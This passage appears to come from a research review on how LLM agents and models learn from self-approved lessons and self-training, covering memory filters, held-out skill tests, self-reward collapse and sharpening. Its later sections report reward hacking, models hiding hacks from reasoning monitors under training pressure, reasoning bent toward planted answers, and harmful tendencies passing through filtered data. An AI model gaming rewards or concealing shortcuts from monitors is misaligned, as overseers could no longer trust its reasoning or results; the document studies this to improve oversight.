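WikiTrace links each lesson to one attempt. Du describes a stricter rule called reflection grounding, which requires the model to cite specific episodes for every general claim it stores. For example, to record that an outside service is unreliable, the model might have to cite three separate failures. The citations add little to the text the model writes, and a person can open the cited episodes and check them.

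The rule discourages claims with no basis, but Du notes that the cited episodes may be unrepresentative. The shop's agent could support its false lesson by accurately citing three customers who each had fewer than 20 orders. The same model also chooses the episodes, so this evidence is independent of the critic only if someone else looks for counterexamples.

Episodes where the agent was already following a lesson should not count as evidence for that lesson. WikiTrace excludes them by drawing all its lessons from attempts the agent made without memory.

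### Testing lessons on other tasks

A system can also test a lesson before storing it by having the agent use it on tasks that played no part in writing it. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, use this method to improve a single document of instructions, called a skill. They divide the tasks into three groups, for training, selection and final testing. Each round of improvement has four steps:

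1. The agent attempts a batch of training tasks, usually 40, with the current skill.
2. An optimiser model reads the successes and failures and proposes edits to the skill. By default, the system applies at most four at once.
3. The agent attempts the selection tasks with the edited skill.
4. The system keeps the edits only if the score rises, and rejects ties. It shows rejected edits to the optimiser in later steps of the same pass through the training tasks, so that it can avoid repeating them.

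GPT-5.5's average score on the final test tasks of six benchmarks rose from 58.8% without a skill to 82.3% with the finished skills, which took only one to four accepted rounds of edits. But untested instructions can badly hurt performance. A skill that GPT-5.5 wrote from a general description of the task lowered GPT-5.4's score on OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, from 50.0% to 20.4%.

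These results do not show how much the selection test contributes, because the main ablations removed other parts of the system and kept the test. Removing the memory of rejected edits lowered scores by 1.6 to 4.6 points on three benchmarks.

The scores come from the benchmarks, so this check doesn't depend on any model's assessment of the lesson, even when one model both does the tasks and writes the edits. The check also takes a lot of compute. On ALFWorld, the system had 39 training tasks but 140 selection tasks, and it had to run the selection tasks for every candidate skill. Since any rise in the score is enough to pass, a useless edit can still pass by luck. A harmful edit can also pass if it comes with three good ones.

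The selection tasks must include a situation in which the lesson fails. If 10% of a shop's customers have more than 20 orders, a random set of 20 questions, each about a different customer, has a 12% chance of including none of those customers. A test on such a set could not expose the false lesson about the orders page.

Improvement on the tasks that produced a skill is weaker evidence than improvement on new tasks. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 21 skills that had raised scores on their training tasks. On new tasks, five kept the whole improvement, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. The weak skills often hard-coded details that should have varied, such as column names, or turned the remedy for one failure into a rule for every task.

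Having a language model read the finished skills is a cheaper check that can find many of these faults. When Piao and colleagues gave a model pairs of skills to read, it ranked them in the same order as the tests in 86% of cases. *EvoSkill v2* (2026) reports that skills developed with only pass-or-fail feedback matched SkillOpt's on spreadsheet tasks and beat them on banking tasks, at a fraction of SkillOpt's cost.

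### Learning from later results

A system that cannot run separate tests can track how often the agent succeeds when it uses each stored lesson. ReMe, built by Cao and colleagues, uses Xiong and colleagues' deletion rule with a threshold of 50% success. Adding the rule barely changed the average success rate, which went from 45.0% to 45.2%, but the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in four attempts rose from 64.7% to 68.0%.

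This score takes almost no effort to keep, but it depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the quality of the lesson. On AppWorld, the same agent succeeded 15.0% of the time without memory and 24.7% with ReMe. A typical lesson there would fall well below the 50% threshold even if it helped. On easy tasks, a lesson that lowered success from 90% to 70% would stay in memory.

ReMe treats lessons from new failures more strictly. The agent retries the task with the lesson, up to three times, and stores the lesson only if a retry succeeds. A successful retry is some evidence that the lesson works, although the success may be due to chance.

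A better measure compares the result with what would have happened without the lesson. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, combine this comparison with a measure of certainty. Their system, BEAM, describes its belief about whether a stored lesson will help as a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible probabilities from 0 to 1. Its mean is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta},$$

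where $\alpha$ represents evidence that the lesson helps and $\beta$ represents evidence that it does not. With no evidence, both are 1.

Suppose each success adds 1 to $\alpha$ and each failure adds 1 to $\beta$. A lesson that helped in its only trial has a mean of 2/3, or 67%. A lesson that helped in 97 of 100 trials has a mean of 98/102, or 96%, and a much narrower curve. Ranking by raw success rate would ignore the amount of evidence and put the barely tested lesson first, at 100% against 97%.

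BEAM uses a small trained model to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the lesson and the new task together, instead of simply counting successes, so a lesson can rank high for one task and low for another. The system then draws a random value from each lesson's curve and retrieves the lessons with the highest values. Lessons with little evidence have wide curves, so their values are sometimes high enough for them to be retrieved and tested.

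After the task, the agent repeats it with one retrieved lesson left out at a time. The contribution of lesson $i$ is

$$A_i = R - R_{-i},$$

where $R$ is 1 if the agent was right with all the lessons and 0 if it was wrong, and $R_{-i}$ is the result without lesson $i$. If the shop's agent reports 410 dollars with the false lesson and the correct 655 without it, the lesson's contribution is −1. BEAM uses these contributions, along with the overall results, to train the small model.

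BEAM raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's average score across five benchmarks from 48.2% without memory to 53.4%, while the best of five other methods reached 49.5%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, BEAM raised the average from 48.6% to 54.6%, and the best other method reached 52.1%. BEAM also makes several attempts per task and writes a fresh summary of the retrieved lessons, so the weighting explains only part of this improvement. Still, when Xu and colleagues selected lessons by similarity alone, scores fell on all three benchmarks they checked.

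The main drawback is the number of reruns, since the agent needs five extra runs to judge five retrieved lessons. A single rerun is also a noisy comparison. In the WikiTrace experiments, 9.7% of repeat runs failed on tasks that the agent usually solved, and BEAM would count such a chance failure as evidence about a lesson.

### Tracing a failure to its origin

An agent's wrong answer may come from an operation on its memory many tasks earlier. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adds code to a memory system to record each operation and its inputs and outputs. These records form a graph that shows, for example, which message produced a stored fact, which update changed it and which answer relied on it.

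After a failure, a model starts from the original messages most relevant to the question and its correct answer. It traces their information forward through the operations that used it, looking for the earliest decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it would have led to the right answer, assuming every later operation worked perfectly. The model judges this by reading the records, because rerunning everything after each suspected error would take too much computation.

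Deng and colleagues tested MemTrace on 160 failures that people had traced by hand. The failures concerned facts from conversations, not lessons from tasks. With GPT-5.4, MemTrace identified the faulty operation in 38% of cases. A version that searches the records by keyword found it in 46%, while a model that read the log in a single pass found it in 19%. MemTrace used about 1.9 million tokens and four minutes per failure, compared with 0.3 million tokens and one minute for the keyword version.

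Even this accuracy was enough to guide repairs. Deng and colleagues used the traces to decide which prompts to rewrite in Mem0, a system that extracts facts from conversations and updates them. After three rounds, Mem0's score on questions about long conversations rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. When they rewrote prompts without the traces, the score fell to 44.7%. Rewriting a prompt can prevent similar errors in future, whereas deleting an entry removes only one error.

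The same kind of record could help with error reproduction, in which a wrong lesson returns after someone deletes it. If a developer found that the orders lesson was false, they could use the graph to find which trajectories had used it and which later lessons came from those trajectories.

### Which evidence is independent of the critic?

Later results are independent evidence only if the original critic does not judge them. A critic that accepted the orders lesson might count a wrong total as a success for that lesson. SkillOpt, BEAM and MemTrace all used known answers or benchmark scores in their tests. The deletion rule of Xiong and colleagues also needed reliable verdicts to work well.

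A shop can reuse a set of known answers to test many lessons, whereas a filter on individual attempts needs an answer for every attempt it judges. For example, the shop could work out 50 customers' totals by hand and use them to test every new lesson. With repeated use, some lessons will eventually pass only because they suit those 50 questions, so the shop would need to replace the questions from time to time.

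| Method | New evidence | Main cost | Independent of the original critic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to sources (WikiTrace) | Observations in the original trajectory | 1.17 times the cost of lessons alone | Partly, since the record is fixed but the agent interprets it |
| Cited episodes | Several attempts instead of one | Writing and checking citations | Only if someone else reviews them |
| Held-out tests (SkillOpt) | Scores on other tasks | A full set of runs for each candidate | Yes, if the scores are external |
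| Success after retrieval (ReMe) | Results of later tasks | Very little | Only if the outcomes are external |
| Weighted belief (BEAM) | Results with and without each lesson | One rerun per retrieved lesson | Yes, if the answers are known |
| Tracing (MemTrace) | Operations that led to a failure | 0.3 to 1.9 million tokens per failure | Partly, since the answer is external but a model finds the cause |

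## What happens when a model is trained on reasoning it approved itself?

Training on self-approved reasoning can improve a model when most of what it approves is right. It can also make the model's mistakes more consistent and its self-critique more lenient. In the main experiments, the largest and most lasting gains came when an external check determined which reasoning was correct.

A developer can delete a false lesson from a text store, but can't delete an error from the model's weights. Suppose the developer trains the shop's agent on the March trajectory, in which it stopped at the first page of orders. Each training step makes the text of that trajectory slightly more probable, so the model becomes a little more likely to stop at the first page, perhaps in other programs with long lists too. Going back to an earlier version would remove the error, but also everything else the model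 has learned since.

Training also changes the critic, because the same weights write the solutions and judge them. A model that has learned to stop at the first page may also start marking such attempts as complete. This altered critic then filters the next batch of training data.

### Five rounds of training on filtered solutions

In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Xinyu Zhang compared filters over five rounds of training. The model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, has four billion parameters and started at 80.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In each round, it generated eight solutions to each of 7,473 practice problems, and Zhang trained it on the solutions that a filter accepted.

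The strictest filter accepted a solution only if it reached the known answer and passed three checks by a program. The program recomputed the arithmetic, looked for quantities that changed without explanation, and rejected impossible values such as a negative number of people. The last column below gives scores on MATH-500, a set of harder problems on which the model started at 45.5%.

| Filter | Solutions kept in round 1 | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 3 | GSM8K, round 5 | MATH-500, round 5 |
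|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one random solution per problem) | 7,473 | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| Most common answer | 47,561 | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| Known answer | 46,836 | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| Known answer and step checks | 30,983 | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% | 51.2% |

Without a filter, accuracy rose in the first round, then fell below its starting point by the third. The model's solutions to the same problem also became much more alike. Having less data may explain some of this decline, since the unfiltered version trained on less than a sixth as many solutions as the versions that filtered by answer.

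Filtering by the most common answer is the closest of these methods to self-critique, because it uses only the model's own output. It scored 0.7 points lower than filtering by known answers on GSM8K, which is less than the one or two points by which scores varied between runs, and 1.8 points higher on MATH-500. The two filters probably kept much the same data, because about 78% of the model's first solutions were right, so its most common answer was usually right too. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks that a model mostly fails.

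Only the step checks kept accuracy rising in every round, and they relied on known answers and a program, both external to the model. About 34% of the solutions with the right answer failed at least one check. Zhang calls these lucky guesses, which may be too strong, since a solution could also fail if the model made a mistake and then corrected it. The checks also miss some errors, because a solution passes the arithmetic check if no more than 20% of the calculations the program can read are wrong, or if the program can't read any.

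The experiment also didn't test removing a third of the correct solutions at random, so it can't show how much of the extra gain came from sounder steps and how much from training on a smaller and different set of solutions. The evidence comes from one small model in a single-author study.

### The model's own approval as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a verdict on an attempt can serve directly as the reward. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the model in training also gives the verdicts. The model had to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". A different model turned each instruction into a checklist. The model in training wrote responses, answered yes or no to each checklist item and earned a reward based on its own answers.

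If the critic is fixed, the model can raise its reward only by writing responses that the critic likes better. If the critic shares the model's weights, the reward also rises when the critic becomes more lenient. For a simple yes-or-no verdict, the average reward is the share of attempts that the critic accepts,

$$\text{reward} = pt + (1-p)f,$$

where $p$ is the success rate, $t$ the true acceptance rate and $f$ the false acceptance rate. With $p = 0.6$, $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.4$, the reward is 0.64. Raising the success rate to 70% brings it to 0.68. Raising the false acceptance rate to 60% brings it to 0.72, although the work is no better. A critic that approves everything brings it to 1.

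Dash and colleagues call this end point "always-yes collapse". In their test without safeguards, the model's score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. They also point out that the critic has to judge the responses that are easiest for the model to write, which are the ones it is most likely to be overconfident about.

When the critic was a fixed copy of the initial model, the score hardly moved, reaching 73.8% after 200 steps. This suggests the collapse came mainly from changes to the critic during training, although the two runs differed in length. Training with a fixed critic of this quality also brought no useful improvement.

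To prevent the collapse, Dash and colleagues changed the training in four ways:

- The model judged each checklist item several times, which made the reward less noisy.
- It practised judging responses for which the right verdict was known.
- It also practised on its own recent responses, using its earlier verdicts as labels when most of its votes agreed.
- It paid a penalty for "yes" votes on responses that had failed at least one item.

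| Source of the verdicts | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Fixed copy of the initial model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, with known verdicts, three votes and a strong penalty | 100 | 74.8% |
| The same with a weaker penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| With recent responses added | 100 | 76.3% |
| With recent responses and eight votes | 100 | 77.0% |
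| A separate 20-billion-parameter model | 500 | 84.2% |
| A program that checks the real requirements | 500 | 88.9% |

The best version with safeguards gained about three points. Its runs lasted only 100 steps, so it's unclear whether the safeguards would still work after 400. The known verdicts also gave the critic a source of truth outside the model, much like the known answers and test cases that other groups have used to train models to judge themselves.

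Self-critique seems to add little when the reward already uses known answers. *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models* (Parab, 2026) had models ask what would follow if a step in their solution were wrong, then write alternative solutions. Training rewarded correct answers and gave a bonus for repairing errors. The abstract gives gains of 6.7 to 12.4 points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but the detailed results for four small models on GSM8K show gains of only 0.2 to 2.7 points.

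### Rewards for agreement and confidence

A developer can also reward a model for agreeing with itself or for being confident, without asking it to judge its own reasoning. A majority-vote reward goes to every attempt that reaches the most common answer. A self-certainty reward increases as the model concentrates its predictions on fewer possible next words at each point in its text.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a training loop in which a majority vote among the model's current answers supplies the label at every step, so the labels change as the model does. The model can earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong.

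*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested both rewards on Qwen and Llama models, using 1,024 training problems. Self-certainty made performance collapse in every setting. With majority voting, only a Qwen model with extra training on maths text made lasting gains, on both maths and science problems. A general-purpose Qwen model improved on science at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

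In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found this rise and fall with every reward they tested that came from a model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers. The timing of the fall depended more on the model's initial abilities than on the details of the method. But training on small datasets did not cause a collapse, even when the model's initial answers were all wrong.

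He and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that self-verification can avoid the collapse on problems that are easier to check than to solve. Dash and colleagues' result shows that not every kind of self-judgment avoids it. The results may differ because a critic has less room to become lenient when the task ties its verdict closely to fixed rules.

Better preparation can also make majority voting work. Rahman and colleagues took a Llama model that had failed to learn when majority votes supplied the reward. They trained it first on about 52 billion tokens of maths text, then on worked solutions to 43,500 problems, all with correct final answers. The model then improved with the same majority-vote reward. It did not improve in this way when the reasoning was removed from the worked solutions. The method worked without known answers only after the model had learned from a large amount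 of outside material.

Other researchers have tried to make the votes more reliable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares a model's answers to a question with its answers to a rephrased version. In its experiments, vote accuracy stayed stable with this method but fell sharply with ordinary majority voting. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, a safeguard that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. The survey cautions that the reward still comes from the model's own answers. For example, rephrasing the question about March would not help the shop's agent, because it would believe the first page was complete under either wording.

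### Sharpening

Self-training adds no information from outside the model, so it isn't obvious why it should ever help. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain it as sharpening, in which training concentrates a model on the responses that it already rates most highly. For a question $x$, a sharpened model approximately gives

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x),$$

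the response $y$ with the highest self-reward. The self-reward can be the model's verdict, the size of the majority or, in the simplest case, the probability that the model assigns to the whole response.

A model writes one word fragment at a time and can't compare every possible continuation, so it may not produce its highest-rated response. A developer can find good responses by sampling many and picking the best. Training on these teaches the model to produce similar responses directly, without searching each time.

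Whether this training raises accuracy depends on how often the model's most common answer is right. Suppose a model gives its most common answer to each question 60% of the time. When that answer is wrong, the model gives the right one 30% of the time. Suppose training then makes the model always give its most common answer.

| Questions with a right favourite | Accuracy before sharpening | Accuracy after sharpening |
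|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 54% | 80% |
| 30 of 100 | 39% | 30% |

Even in the first case, the model gets worse on 20 of the questions. It used to answer these correctly 30% of the time and now never does, so repeated attempts no longer help. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, majority-vote rewards push the probability of the model's most common answer towards 1, whether that answer is right or wrong.

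The model must also produce its favourite response often enough for sampling to find it. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^* \mid x)}\right],$$

the average over questions of one divided by the probability of the favourite response $y^*$. If that probability is always one in 20, then $C$ is 20. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to $C$.

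In their main training experiment, they drew 50 responses to each problem and trained a model on the one it had rated most probable. Relative to its starting level, the accuracy of the small model Phi-3.5-Mini rose by 19% on competition maths problems, 12% on logic questions and only 2% on GSM8K. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because they come from the best point in each training run, which a developer without known answers could not have identified.

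Choosing the most probable response sometimes lowered accuracy in tests without training. In some cases, the model was too weak to rate responses reliably. In others, the method favoured short responses. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so longer text usually scores lower, and a response that skips the reasoning can be rated highly even if its answer is worse.

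### Why wrong votes can do little harm

Sharpening treats each question separately, but training on one question also affects the answers to others. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained a model with majority-vote rewards and tested it on new problems. Training often corrected majority answers that had been wrong, at about three times the rate expected by chance.

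They explain this by the way reinforcement learning combines problems. Each update in their main experiment used 256 problems and changed weights that all of them share. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output for that problem. A single wrong label therefore has little effect, and wrong labels do serious damage only when many of them push the weights in the same direction.

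Wilson and colleagues compared the updates that majority votes and known answers would produce from the same responses. In five models, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, after correcting for the random choice of problems. They also examined 76 problems where the majority answer was wrong, and the majority-vote update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

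Random errors weaken the update without turning it. If each verdict is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and the errors are independent, the expected update is

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon) \times \text{the correct update}.$$

When 30% of verdicts are wrong at random, the update is 40% as large but keeps its direction. Wilson and colleagues then reversed the same number of verdicts by a single rule, rejecting the longest correct responses and accepting the shortest wrong ones, and the update no longer kept its direction. This contrast fits Rad and colleagues' theory, described in an earlier section, that a checker's random mistakes affect only the speed of learning as long as the checker favours correct answers.

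An agent's false beliefs can make it repeat the same error across tasks, which is more dangerous than making unrelated errors. If the shop's agent makes unrelated arithmetic slips in 50 tasks, their effects on its weights may largely cancel out. But if it stops at the first page in all 50, training on each wrongly approved piece of reasoning strengthens the same habit.

The comparison covers individual updates, and small differences can build up over a full training run. When Wilson and colleagues compared the models' majority answers on new problems, the model trained on known answers was still more accurate.

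Some models also tolerate wrong labels better than others. Rahman and colleagues replaced a share of the known answers with the model's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced. Llama models did worse on the same subjects once half of the answers were wrong, as did a Qwen model on graph puzzles. On maths, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast with right and wrong labels, which suggests it was largely memorising the labels.

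### How good does selection have to be?

Selection can be far from perfect and still make generated data useful. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analysed a simple case in which one model labels examples as belonging to one of two classes, a filter removes some of them, and a new model trains on the rest. Model collapse is the decline that can follow when models train on generated data. With unlimited data, the new model learns the classes perfectly if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

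$$\frac{1}{1 + f/t},$$

where $t$ and $f$ are again the filter's true and false acceptance rates. Above that point, it learns the exact opposite of the truth.

The condition is equivalent to $pt > (1-p)f$, which means that more than half of the accepted labels must be right. With $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.4$, this holds as long as fewer than two-thirds of the labels are wrong before filtering. Without a filter, the limit is one half.

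This requirement is stricter than the one Rad and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, where $t$ only has to exceed $f$. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time, the same filter meets their condition but fails this one, because only 46% of what it accepts is correct.

The exact limit applies to problems with two classes, where each item has only one possible wrong label. Most problems have many possible wrong answers, so the right answer may stand out even when it is in the minority. Feng and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts the eigenvalues of a matrix, which are numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. Only 20.2% of its predictions were accurate to within 1%. A new model trained on ten million of these predictions without a filter did worse than the original, while a perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. The new model matched the original when the filter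 kept every accurate prediction and about half of the inaccurate ones. By the precision formula, only about a third of that data was accurate, but many of the other predictions may have been nearly right and so less harmful than typical wrong answers.

The model could not do this filtering itself. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was accurate for 60.4% of the matrices. But the candidate it rated most probable was accurate for only 19.2%, slightly less than when it gave a single answer.

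Self-selection worked better for news summaries. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on an eighth of a collection of articles, then used it to summarise the whole collection. Training on the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability produced a better model than the original. A Llama 3 model wrote better summaries but was worse at choosing among Llama 2's, and its choices were about as useful as random ones.

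Feng and colleagues attribute the gain from self-selection to the new articles. The filter chose pairs of articles and summaries, so it could favour articles that were easy to learn from. In the matrix task, it could only choose among answers to the same problem. A model can therefore benefit from training on its own selections even if it is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Training on corrupted reasoning

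Filters that inspect each step are based on the assumption that a model learns worse reasoning from flawed steps. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) found evidence against this in small models trained from scratch on formal problems. Some models learned from correct reasoning traces and their solutions, and others from traces whose steps had nothing to do with the problem. Both groups performed about equally well, and the models trained on corrupted traces did better on problems unlike those in training. Even models trained only on correct traces sometimes reached a right solution through invalid steps.

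This is a reason to doubt that a filter should discard every correct solution with a flawed step. Such solutions can still be useful training data, and a strict filter may remove many of them. It also makes Zhang's missing comparison more important, because if flawed steps do little harm, some of the gain from the step checks may have come from other differences in the data.

The experiment doesn't show that false acceptances are harmless, because it corrupted the reasoning steps but left the solutions intact. A self-critique filter often accepts traces that end in a wrong answer, and training on those teaches both the reasoning and the wrong answer. The models also started with no knowledge of language, so they had no basis for treating the steps as meaningful statements. A pretrained model may react differently to a trace containing the statement that a page lists every order.

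A false step that does little harm in training could still be dangerous in a text store, where the agent reads it and may act on it.

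## Does approving the text of a trace remove the error behind it?

Self-critique removes only the errors that the critic can find in a trace's text, so an agent that reuses an approved trace may still pick up others. The trace may reach the right answer by a method that fails in other cases, or omit a shortcut that the model took. A model trained on the trace can also acquire tendencies that don't appear in the text.

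### Right answers from wrong methods

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,528 solutions that eleven models gave to hard problems in maths, physics and chemistry. It calls a solution hacked if the answer is right but a shortcut replaces the reasoning the problem is meant to test. For example, a model may recall a plausible formula and check that it fits the given facts without ruling out other formulas. An unusual method doesn't count as a hack if it properly establishes the answer.

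Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, and the researchers used these labels to tune a panel of three models. The panel flagged a solution by majority vote, and no model judged its own work. It flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% to competition problems and 37.4% to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. The next table shows how many correct answers on the harder problems came from flagged solutions.

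| Model | Answers that were correct | Share of correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

A filter that compared answers with a key would admit all of these solutions. Checking each step might not help either, because a model can test several candidates correctly without showing that the one it chose is the only possibility.

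Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the solutions that experts called hacked and wrongly flagged only 17% of the others. But these errors cancel out when about 30% of solutions are hacked, and below that level a panel with the same error rates would overestimate the share. The panel must have been more accurate on textbook problems, where it flagged very few solutions, but the true shares for the better models could be higher or lower than those in the table.

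A shortcut that defeats the purpose of an exam question can also be a good method for an agent. One problem asked for six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested odd numbers nearby until it found six primes with the right product. Because a whole number has only one set of prime factors, the matching product proves the answer. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the intended number theory, but the same search would work on similar problems. An agent should therefore store this trace and exclude those in which a guess merely happened to fit.

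Asking for rigour in advance can reduce such guesses. Ren and colleagues tried instructions that discouraged shortcuts and let the model reply that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. As the instructions became stricter, the share of correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share that were both correct and unflagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. If a filter kept every correct answer, the stricter instructions would reduce the share of stored traces that were flagged from 16% to 6%, but the store would also hold about a tenth fewer unflagged traces. The panel read only the text, however, so some models may have passed by presenting their guesses as derivations.

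### Reasoning that does not support the answer

A trace can also contain reasoning that had little effect on the model's answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) looked for such reasoning in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of task, including geometry, small sudokus and matrix puzzles, and rewarded only its final answers. They measured two properties of its traces before and after training.

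Causal importance measures how much the model's answer depends on its reasoning. Yu and colleagues cut each trace off after every token and had the model answer immediately. If $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after $k$ of the trace's $T$ tokens, then

$$\text{causal importance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} D(p_k, p_T),$$

where $D$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are. The score is near zero if the model was just as likely to give that answer before it began to reason.

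Sufficiency measures whether the reasoning alone points to an answer. The researchers deleted the answer from the trace and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The trace passed if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times.

Training raised accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both scores ended up low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well. One of these tasks required applying a series of changes to a matrix, and the model's traces shrank to vague plans that listed the changes without carrying them out. A critic might find nothing false in such a trace, but another agent would learn little from it.

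This problem may be smaller in models that first learn from good examples of reasoning. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on 64 traces from a stronger one before reinforcement learning, sufficiency on eight of the worst tasks ended at about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without those traces. Rewarding either property also improved both, with little effect on accuracy.

### Shortcuts that the trace leaves out

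Selecting traces by their text can change what a model writes more than what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, and the model came to mention its reward hacks less often. A reward hack is a way of scoring well without doing the intended task, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected results.

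Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures. The run was not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the other run. If a critic had caught every hack that the reasoning mentioned and missed all the others, its false acceptance rate for hacks would have risen from 11% to 36% during the run with the decline, even though the critic had not changed.

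A KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its original outputs during training, can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models trained with this penalty that learned to hack while their reasoning described a real attempt at the problem. This may be because the original reasoning rarely mentioned hacks, so the penalty favoured text that didn't mention them either.

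A model that uses a hidden shortcut sometimes leaves a visible error in its trace. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) planted the answers to maths problems in the prompts, disguised as problem ID numbers, and trained small models on them. For one problem, about counting the ways to arrange seven books under certain rules, the planted answer was 48. In its trace, the model calculated 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 as 48, but the product is 96. The model had apparently adjusted its reasoning to reach the planted answer.

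### From training on the reasoning to filtering it

Google's result came from direct pressure on the reasoning during training, whereas a filter only leaves traces out of the training data. But if the filter's critic catches only the shortcuts that traces mention, the filter also favours traces that don't mention shortcuts, and any shortcuts left in the training data will be unmentioned.

An invented example shows how this could develop. Of 100 attempts, 70 are honest, 27 use a shortcut and mention it, and 3 use one without mentioning it. Honest attempts succeed half the time, while shortcuts always appear to succeed. The filter keeps attempts that appear successful and mention no shortcut. After training on the kept attempts, the model produces new attempts in the same mix.

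The first round keeps 35 honest attempts and 3 silent shortcuts. Silent shortcuts pass the filter twice as often as honest attempts, so the ratio of silent shortcuts to honest attempts doubles each round.

| Rounds of filtering and training | Share of attempts that use a shortcut |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 5 | 58% |

The filter seems to work well after one round, but after four, shortcuts are more common than at the start and none of the traces include any mention of them. Shortcuts spread because they appear to succeed more often than honest work. If both appeared to succeed equally often, shortcuts would stay at 4% after the first round.

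Google's figures therefore don't predict the effect of a single round of filtering, which could well reduce shortcuts overall. They give more reason for concern about loops that filter and train many times, especially on tasks where cheating is rewarded. Direct pressure probably changes a model's writing faster than a filter does, because it can act against each mention.

Google's policy seems to cover both. According to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids training against the monitors that read its models' reasoning or "using monitor outputs as a training signal". Choosing training data by a monitor's verdict would be one such use. Google does use what the monitors find to fix weaknesses in its training tasks. Companies can break such policies by accident, as Anthropic did. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained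 against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, about 8% of training episodes for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, were affected.

### Tendencies that survive filtering

Training data can pass on a tendency that no reader could find in it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that broke the required format and trained a copy of the original model on the rest, without the owl prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model named the owl 12% of the time, and the trained copy named it more than 60% of the time.

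Cloud and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers on other subjects. They then had this model solve maths problems and kept only the reasoning traces that were correct and showed no sign of harmful intent. When they trained a copy of the original model on these traces, it also gave some harmful answers to unrelated questions.

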